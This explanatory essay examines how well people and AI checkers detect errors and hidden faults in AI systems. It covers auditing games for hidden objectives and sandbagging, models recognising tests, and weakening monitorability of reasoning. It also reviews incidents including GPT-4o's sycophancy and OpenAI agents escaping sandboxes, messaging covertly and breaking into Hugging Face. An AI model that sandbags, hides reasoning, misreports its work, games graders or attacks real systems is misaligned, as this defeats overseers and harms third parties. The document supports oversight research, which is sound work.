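The wording of a request can also affect whether a model looks for errors or judges quality. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the open model Pixtral-Large caught 14% or 18% of errors with an ordinary request, depending on whether it saw the figures, and 25% when told to verify the paper. With the ordinary request, neither of the study's two models caught any cases in which the text reversed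 a trend in the data.

### When the checker shares the author's weaknesses

If a model has learned that the usual dose of a drug is 50 milligrams, when it is 5, it will write 50 in a report and approve 50 when it reviews the report. Another model trained on much the same text may have learned the same error. If models often share errors in this way, adding AI checkers will remove fewer errors than you would expect from their individual catch rates.

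Models also overlook errors in their own work that they have the knowledge to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected errors in their own output far less often than errors in text from elsewhere. On its measure, this blind spot averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Different models find partly different problems, but they also make many of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors coincided more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. More accurate checkers may therefore be less independent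 of the models they check.

Because of this overlap, pooling several checkers catches fewer errors than it would if their misses were independent. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same review system, and individual models caught from 33.0% to 71.6% of the planted errors. Together they caught 83.3%, whereas models with independent misses would have caught over 99%. Pooling all the systems in Litvak's test raised the catch from 71 errors to 93, but if their misses had been independent, almost no errors would have gone uncaught. Some errors may be hard for any reader to catch, but knowing that doesn't help the person relying on the checkers.

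Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, studied which kind of second model helps most in detecting errors. One model answers a question, and another reads the answer without writing anything. Perplexity measures how unlikely the answer's words are according to the second model. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that model assigns to the words. Four words with a probability of 0.5 each give a perplexity of 2, and lowering one of those probabilities to 0.001 raises it to about 9.5. A high value suggests that something is wrong but doesn't identify what.

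They scored the method by how often a wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a signal based on the first model's own uncertainty. What made a good checker depended on the task:

- On MMLU, a checker of similar size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger one.
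- On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, stronger checkers did better. Pairs with a large gap in ability averaged 78%, and pairs with a small gap averaged 59%.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no clear pattern.

The method failed when the checker had the same weaknesses as the author. For one pair with almost equal accuracy on TriviaQA, it scored 42%, which is worse than guessing, while the author's own uncertainty scored 85%. The models were small and most of the answers were short, so the pattern may not hold for long reports. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker weaker than the author, which people may need if they trust only their older and less capable AI systems.

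Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI checking could do harm as well as miss errors if the checkers share weaknesses with the systems they check. In their model, companies can safely automate a task if checking the result costs less than they are willing to spend. Cheap AI checkers bring more tasks under that limit, so more work appears to be verified. If the checkers miss the same errors as the systems that did the work, hidden errors build up while the official figures look stable.

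For example, suppose the hospital's AI checker catches 90% of planted faults but only 40% of the kinds of fault that the AI programmer tends to make. If the new software has 100 such faults, the managers will expect about 10 to remain after checking, but 60 will. They may then decide they no longer need human reviewers, who might have found some of the faults the checker missed.

Catalini and colleagues assume that the errors are strongly correlated but don't estimate the correlation. The pooled results suggest a moderate problem, since extra models find extra errors. But those results come from planted errors, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would miss the mistakes that a closely related model makes naturally. An organisation could find out by having people check a random sample of the work its AI checker had passed, if they were able to judge it.

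### Who reads the false reports

Running a checker more often finds more errors but also produces more false reports. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. On average, someone would have to run it ten times and sort through about 100 issues to find one critical error. PAT is meant to avoid this by coordinating its agents and filtering their reports, but the published test of it does not include a precision figure. Of the authors who answered the survey, 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

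Zubeldia and colleagues had each system review unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. This rate isn't directly comparable with SPOT's much worse result, because Zubeldia and colleagues accepted any valid complaint, however minor, while Son and colleagues accepted only the listed errors. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

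Even valid complaints take time to read. The best system in the study by Nguyen and colleagues made an average of 19 comments per paper. Suppose a journal used it on 1,000 papers, 20 of which had a fatal error, and it caught 71.6% of those. The editors would receive 19,000 comments and find about 14 fatal errors. At five minutes per comment, reading them all would take nearly 1,600 hours, or about 110 hours for each fatal error found. Many of the other comments might improve the papers, but an editor who only wants to stop bad papers needs the serious complaints listed first, and the FLAWS results suggest that models were not yet good at ranking them that way.

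A yes-or-no answer about whether an article contains errors is quick to read, but it doesn't help an editor decide which articles to distrust if the answer is nearly always yes. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors". One of them flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. A manual check found that some of the reported errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

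AI checkers save people the most work when they attach evidence that is easy to test. PAT's counterexample probably took a mathematician far less time to check than the whole proof would have, and anyone can rerun a script that shows a wrong total. A specialist may have to reread the entire paper to assess a complaint that an argument is "not convincingly established", unless a machine-checked proof is available.

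### Errors that are in no benchmark

SPOT contains only errors that someone had already noticed, so it can't measure how often AI would find errors that every reader has missed. PAT found some errors of this kind for conference authors, but nobody knows how many more it missed in the same papers.

Researchers who plant errors don't have to wait for somebody to find a mistake, but a person or an AI has to think of each error. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by AI may be the kinds that AI checkers recognise most easily. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and unsuitable experiments because such faults often have no clear right answer. This omission matters most in fields such as alignment research, where experts disagree about what counts as an error.

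AI systems are known to be poor at noticing omissions. Litvak deleted a psychology paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and excluded data. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No AI system mentioned the omission. Litvak suggests estimating how common each kind of error is from how often the checkers catch it. If they catch a tenth of the errors of some kind, for instance, the estimated total would be ten times the number they found. Litvak notes that this method fails for kinds of error that no system catches, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero.

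The authors in these tests also weren't trying to get errors past the checker. Teo and colleagues found that AI reviewers can still be manipulated by text placed in a paper. An AI author that wanted to hide a flaw could go further by testing different versions on a copy of the checker until one passed.

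## Tests for hidden faults in the AI itself

An AI's finished work may not show whether the AI would try to get a flaw past a checker. If the hospital finds a wrong dose in one module, it can repair that module, but if the cause lies in the AI that wrote it, the same thing may go wrong in later modules and in other work. Developers therefore test the AI as well as its work. They put it in invented situations and watch what it does, and sometimes they examine its training data or its internal activity.

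Researchers run auditing games to see how much these tests miss. One team trains a fault into the model itself, rather than planting an error in its work, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is.

### A hidden objective that three of four teams found

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during RLHF, by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* by Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about AI systems with this objective. The documents listed those systems' habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the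 model to show some of the habits, and it picked up the others without further training.

Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed.

This is more encouraging for developers, who have that kind of access, than for a hospital that rents the model. It may be too encouraging even for developers. The training data contained documents describing the objective, so a team that searched well could find the fault more or less spelled out. A fault that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The teams also had only one model to examine, and it was faulty, so the game could not measure false alarms. On the other hand, the teams had to identify the objective, which is closer to diagnosis than to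 noticing, so spotting too much chocolate would not have been enough to win.

### Deliberate underperformance

Detection went much worse in a game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked investigators to find models that were sandbagging, or concealing what they can do. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things, so a model that underperforms on those tests may get too few safeguards.

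The red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least ten percentage points higher on one of the tests, which proved that they had the ability. The other three were sound. The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

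In the first round, a similar-sized team of investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three sound models, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. Passing every model would have been correct for three. In the second round, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

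An earlier trial game suggests that the red team's effort mattered a lot. In the trial, the red team barely tried to win, and the investigators had just 40 person-hours. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, but the investigators missed one sandbagger.

Training was better at removing sandbagging than at revealing it. When the researchers trained a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test, its full performance came back every time. But the same training sometimes improved a sound model too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer could train every model this way without learning which ones needed it, much as Goldwasser's client can remove a backdoor without discovering whether there was one. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags because of its own goals may be harder to fix than one with a password.

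The two games covered ten models and one team of investigators, too small a sample to give a general catch rate. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to plan it in writing that somebody might have read. Still, this game is closer than Anthropic's game to a developer's position, because a developer doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to avoid flagging sound models as faulty.

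### When a model recognises a test

An AI's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it has no hidden faults if the AI can tell it is being tested, because it may behave well only during tests.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that a faulty model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests. If it never recognises a test, ten clean results reduce the 10% to about 0.01%. If it recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it misbehaves in only 2% of tests overall, and ten clean results reduce the 10% only to about 8%. A faulty model that never recognises tests has less than a 1% chance of passing seven in a row, while one that recognises 96% of them would have to take about 230 tests before its chance of passing them all fell below 1%.

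AISI reported the 96% figure in December 2026. It is the share of test cases in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also describes this finding. The calculation is a worst case, because a model can consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave as it otherwise would.

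Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. The score was 6 or more in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

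cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices changed the model's behaviour, or even of whether they made it better or worse. This is a serious gap. If the model merely added a remark that the scenario looked artificial, developers could still rely on the test, but they couldn't if it had decided not to cheat. Anthropic does acknowledge the problem. It says that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

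A small experiment with Fable 5.2 gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran it in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

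peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used one honeypot. But the follow-up is just as interesting. Over a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, which looked like real progress. Then peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in its scoring, and it cheated. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, anyone who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the new model far more honest than it was.

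Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

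Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, even if the model justifies it by saying it is being tested. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismissed every failure in which the model suspected a test would have dismissed Mythos 5's attempt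 to attack real people's software.

### What visible reasoning still reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it has been one of the best ways to notice a fault. Hubinger observes that in the cases of misalignment found by late 2025, the models' bad reasons appeared directly in this text.

The text is becoming less informative. In May 2026, AISI described how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. By December it had tested for the warning signs, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

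Models used to need written reasoning for hard problems. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the finding doesn't show how often models do it unprompted. Google and OpenAI have both reported that the reasoning of their newest models is harder to monitor than that of earlier ones.

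Visible reasoning still has some use. When OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the monitoring of their own work, for example, their written reasoning remained transparent. AISI thinks monitoring still helps, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A supervisor can still act on a written plan to cheat, but reasoning that shows no such plan is less reassuring than it used to be.

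Hubinger hopes people will be able to examine what a model is thinking even when it doesn't write it down. He argues that a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests, but that it isn't clear it could avoid thinking about what it is doing. The sandbagging game offers some support, since probes of internal activity correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests and did better than reading transcripts. But the red team's harmless habits also set off the probes, and the investigators had trouble deciding when to trust the probes.

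### Open failures and concealed ones

If a model deletes a failing test and mentions the deletion in its report, anyone who reads the report can see the problem, even if they couldn't have written the program. Open failures like this are the strongest support for the view that noticing that an AI has gone wrong is easier than judging the quality of its work.

Sandbagging is different because a low score, by itself, looks like a lack of ability. To notice that something is wrong, an investigator has to know how well the model could have done, and that requires much the same knowledge as judging its work. Similarly, to notice that an AI is doing slightly worse research than it could, its supervisors would need to recognise the better research it didn't do. The extreme case is an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, which no feasible amount of testing will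 find.

One model can fail in both ways, sometimes in the same piece of work. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that some numbers differed from the ones the model had reported, enough to change what the solution did. The cheating was plainly visible in the code, but someone who read only the model's summary would have concluded that the model hadn't cheated.

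Finding a fault also depends on searching the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light only after the company found, in August, a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

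### Whether a deep fault would leak out

To keep a fault hidden, an AI model would have to avoid revealing it in all its ordinary conversations, as well as in tests. Companies run models in enormous numbers of these conversations, so a fault that affects everything a model does should show up in some of them. If a model has 100 million conversations a day and the fault shows in one in a million, it shows 100 times a day. If users recognise and report 1% of those cases, the developer gets one report a day on average.

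Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It concludes that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Its evidence is experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion holds only if they are at least partly independent. The behavioural tests are weaker evidence if a model can recognise them, and experience with earlier models is misleading if those models successfully hid faults.

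Some evidence suggests that one fault in a model leads to others and that people can see the effects. The model in the hidden-objective game learned some bad habits in training and then showed others it hadn't been trained to have. Hubinger notes that models which learn reward hacking can also become misaligned in broader ways. He adds that all the misaligned behaviour that had arisen by accident was overt, and that researchers could bring it out with invented scenarios. If a serious fault usually causes several lesser ones, people have many chances to notice that something is wrong, although they may not realise how serious the cause is.

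But overt faults are the easiest to find, so a record full of them is little evidence of how many concealed ones exist. The hidden objective also affected responses to ordinary requests for recipes, yet the team that could only talk to the model didn't identify it. A fault may also appear only under certain conditions. AISI's sandbaggers performed normally whenever the password was present. An AI that would misbehave only when helping to train its successor might show no fault in any number of conversations about recipes.

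Hubinger expects misaligned models to get better at hiding their misalignment. He thinks much of the crude misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from models imitating fictional AIs. As models become more capable, he expects training to favour imitations of how a real superintelligence would act, and a misaligned superintelligence would be better at hiding. He worries even more about training AI to pursue long projects in the world, such as running a company, because this could produce a model with long-term goals of its own. Such a model would have a reason to behave well in training in order to keep those goals, and training that rewards only results would then not tend to correct them. He wrote in late 2025 that developers had not yet really met this problem.

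Anthropic's report lists two related limits on its argument. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in security tests.

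## Records of deployed systems: who noticed, and how long it took

When a fault gets past a developer's tests, somebody has to notice it while the system is running. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of four such failures between April 2025 and July 2026. Three affected widely used products. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

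In all four cases, people saw signs of the fault before anyone corrected it. A sign here is anything a person saw or a monitoring tool recorded that later turned out to come from the fault. Recognition comes when the people who can correct the fault accept that something is wrong. A user can notice a failure weeks before its developer recognises it.

### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

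The update had done well in OpenAI's usual checks, with generally good results on test questions. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, according to four employees, people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off.

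Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. On either account, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

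Users objected to an overly flattering version of ChatGPT within days of its release. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. Another user said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT reassured them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

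An A/B test judges quality by measuring which of two versions people like better. Here it favoured the faulty version, while the testers' unease and the public complaints suggested that something was wrong with it. That is good evidence that people can notice a failure that their own quality judgements missed. But the A/B test and the public complaints also drew on different numbers of people. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If one in 100,000 of them disliked the flattery enough to complain in public, that would be 5,000 people. An A/B test with 50,000 participants would probably not include even one such person, and if it did, that person would barely affect the average.

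The testers' warning is harder to weigh because OpenAI's account covers how testers felt about only one of the five major updates it had released to GPT-4o within a year. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease about this one would mean little.

OpenAI restored the old version before it understood the cause. By 2 May it had a provisional explanation. It had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. User ratings therefore helped cause a fault that other user feedback exposed. Someone rating a single answer may enjoy a compliment but find a week of compliments tiresome or alarming, and OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much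 on short-term feedback.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it returned people to a version from March that also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder. One of the first signs of trouble had reached OpenAI that same month, when Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that the senders described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had.

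These people were delighted and had no reason to ask OpenAI to correct anything. The crude flattery, which many users found absurd, lasted about five days. Milder flattery seems to have been around for weeks before that, and users' complaints did not force its removal.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, a fault in the computers and software that deliver Claude Sonnet 4 to users began to lower the quality of a small percentage of its answers. The model itself hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first complaints to early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in users' feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

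Another fault appeared on 26 August and affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5. The original fault began affecting more requests on 29 August. Anthropic ended it on 4 September, after 30 days, and the newer one on 5 September, after 10.

The company kept learning about the faults after it had fixed them. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described both as resolved on 9 September, while engineers were still investigating complaints about a different model, Opus 4.1. On 12 September Anthropic added that one of the resolved faults had also affected Opus 3, and said it had found the root causes and put a remedy in place for each. Its full explanation, published on 17 September, covered three faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, they sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or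 broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

Anthropic's own evaluations had not shown the decline. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that corrects its mistakes gets full marks on a test that scores only the final answer, but a user who watches it make them may well conclude that it has got worse.

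Privacy rules then slowed the search for a cause. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept the engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Users who complained on social media without submitting the conversation alerted Anthropic to a problem but gave its engineers little help in finding the cause.

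Some users who noticed the decline also seem to have guessed wrong about its cause. Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic status* that the company responded to accusations by denying that it ever lowered quality on purpose because of demand. He also mentions earlier faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. With the same monitoring, the company took a month to end another problem.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

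The following spring, users of Claude Code began to complain that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Days | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thought less before answering, unless the user changed a setting | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users said it seemed less intelligent |
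| A bug kept erasing Claude's earlier reasoning after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | 4 | A broader set of tests showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default thinking setting after users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. The company's tests suggested that the lower setting would make Claude much faster and only slightly less capable, and the company told users why it had made the change. When people said that Claude felt less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users left it alone. On 7 April the company restored the old default. Users had noticed a decline that Anthropic already knew about, not a malfunction, and they disagreed with the company about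 whether the extra speed was worth it.

If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to save time when the user came back. Because of the bug, an ordinary programming error, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices.

Several human and automated code reviews missed this bug, as did several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it involved a single bug that the company already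 knew about.

### Why users noticed a decline they couldn't explain

Claude Code's users had an advantage over reviewers and tests because they could compare Claude's work with what it had done for them the week before. They could tell, without a general standard of good programming, that it had forgotten why it edited a file ten minutes earlier. Many of them also used it in ways that Anthropic's tests didn't cover, such as returning to a session after lunch.

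They couldn't identify the cause from any of this. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower setting and the bug were both in effect, so a user to whom Claude seemed less intelligent could have been affected by either or both. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner, which they reported as a separate problem. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, but users who'd had a month of problems might still have blamed an ordinary mistake on the earlier faults.

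Anthropic's engineers had the opposite difficulty. They could read the code, but at first neither their own use nor their tests reproduced the problems. The company credits the users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Users easily noticed that Claude had got worse and could say so in seconds, but the reports that led to a repair took more effort and some skill, because an engineer had to be able to rerun the example.

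Users also have trouble noticing a small decline spread evenly over all their tasks. Suppose Claude completes 80% of a programmer's tasks, and a change lowers this to 77%. The programmer would need about 700 tasks before the shortfall was twice what chance alone would typically produce. An AI developer can run that many test tasks in an afternoon. This fits what happened with the limit on message length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. But while investigating the other complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions to measure the effect of each one, and found the drop using a wider set of tests. The bug was easier for users to notice because it did a lot of visible damage in a few sessions.

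### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The last case involved unreleased models that OpenAI was training and testing as agents, many of which were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first messaged others on 12 May, asking whether any of them had a file it was missing. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent taking part in such exchanges and had seen cases of forbidden internet access.

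On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board during a security test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. One likely reason is that the test was supposed to make agents try to break into software, so suspicious activity had an innocent explanation.

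Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and brought down the internal server that held their messages. The next day, responders found that someone had taken control of the server without permission. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. Rebuilding the server also wiped the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

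OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the outage were not aware of the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The company had this information a week before the outage, since the team in May had seen the messages and the responders in June had identified the board. The leaders repaired the server because that was the part of the problem they could see.

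Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which was the first to notice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based monitoring system that combined several signals and flagged the intrusion. *The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security vendor Anzenna, reports that the system failed to raise the alert's priority and never called anyone on duty. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and said it didn't know which model was responsible.

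On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another, apparently unconnected, internal alert went off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

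In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company took a week to learn what its own agents had done. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says that the monitor it has since installed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so even if it is correct, it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different kind of misbehaviour.

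*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, argues that the agents probed their surroundings and communicated more and more during training, and that none of this was well hidden. OpenAI's figures support the claim that probing and the more serious kinds of communication increased during training. But nobody counted these behaviors as they happened, and OpenAI obtained the figures by searching old records after the break-in.

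### What investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

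Almost all their evidence covered 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the messages in May, OpenAI's reaction to the alerts and the events after 13 July. So outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the main source on why the company took so long to recognise it.

The record has gaps even within that week. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most of them very long. They estimated what was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and the investigators had to estimate when each action took place.

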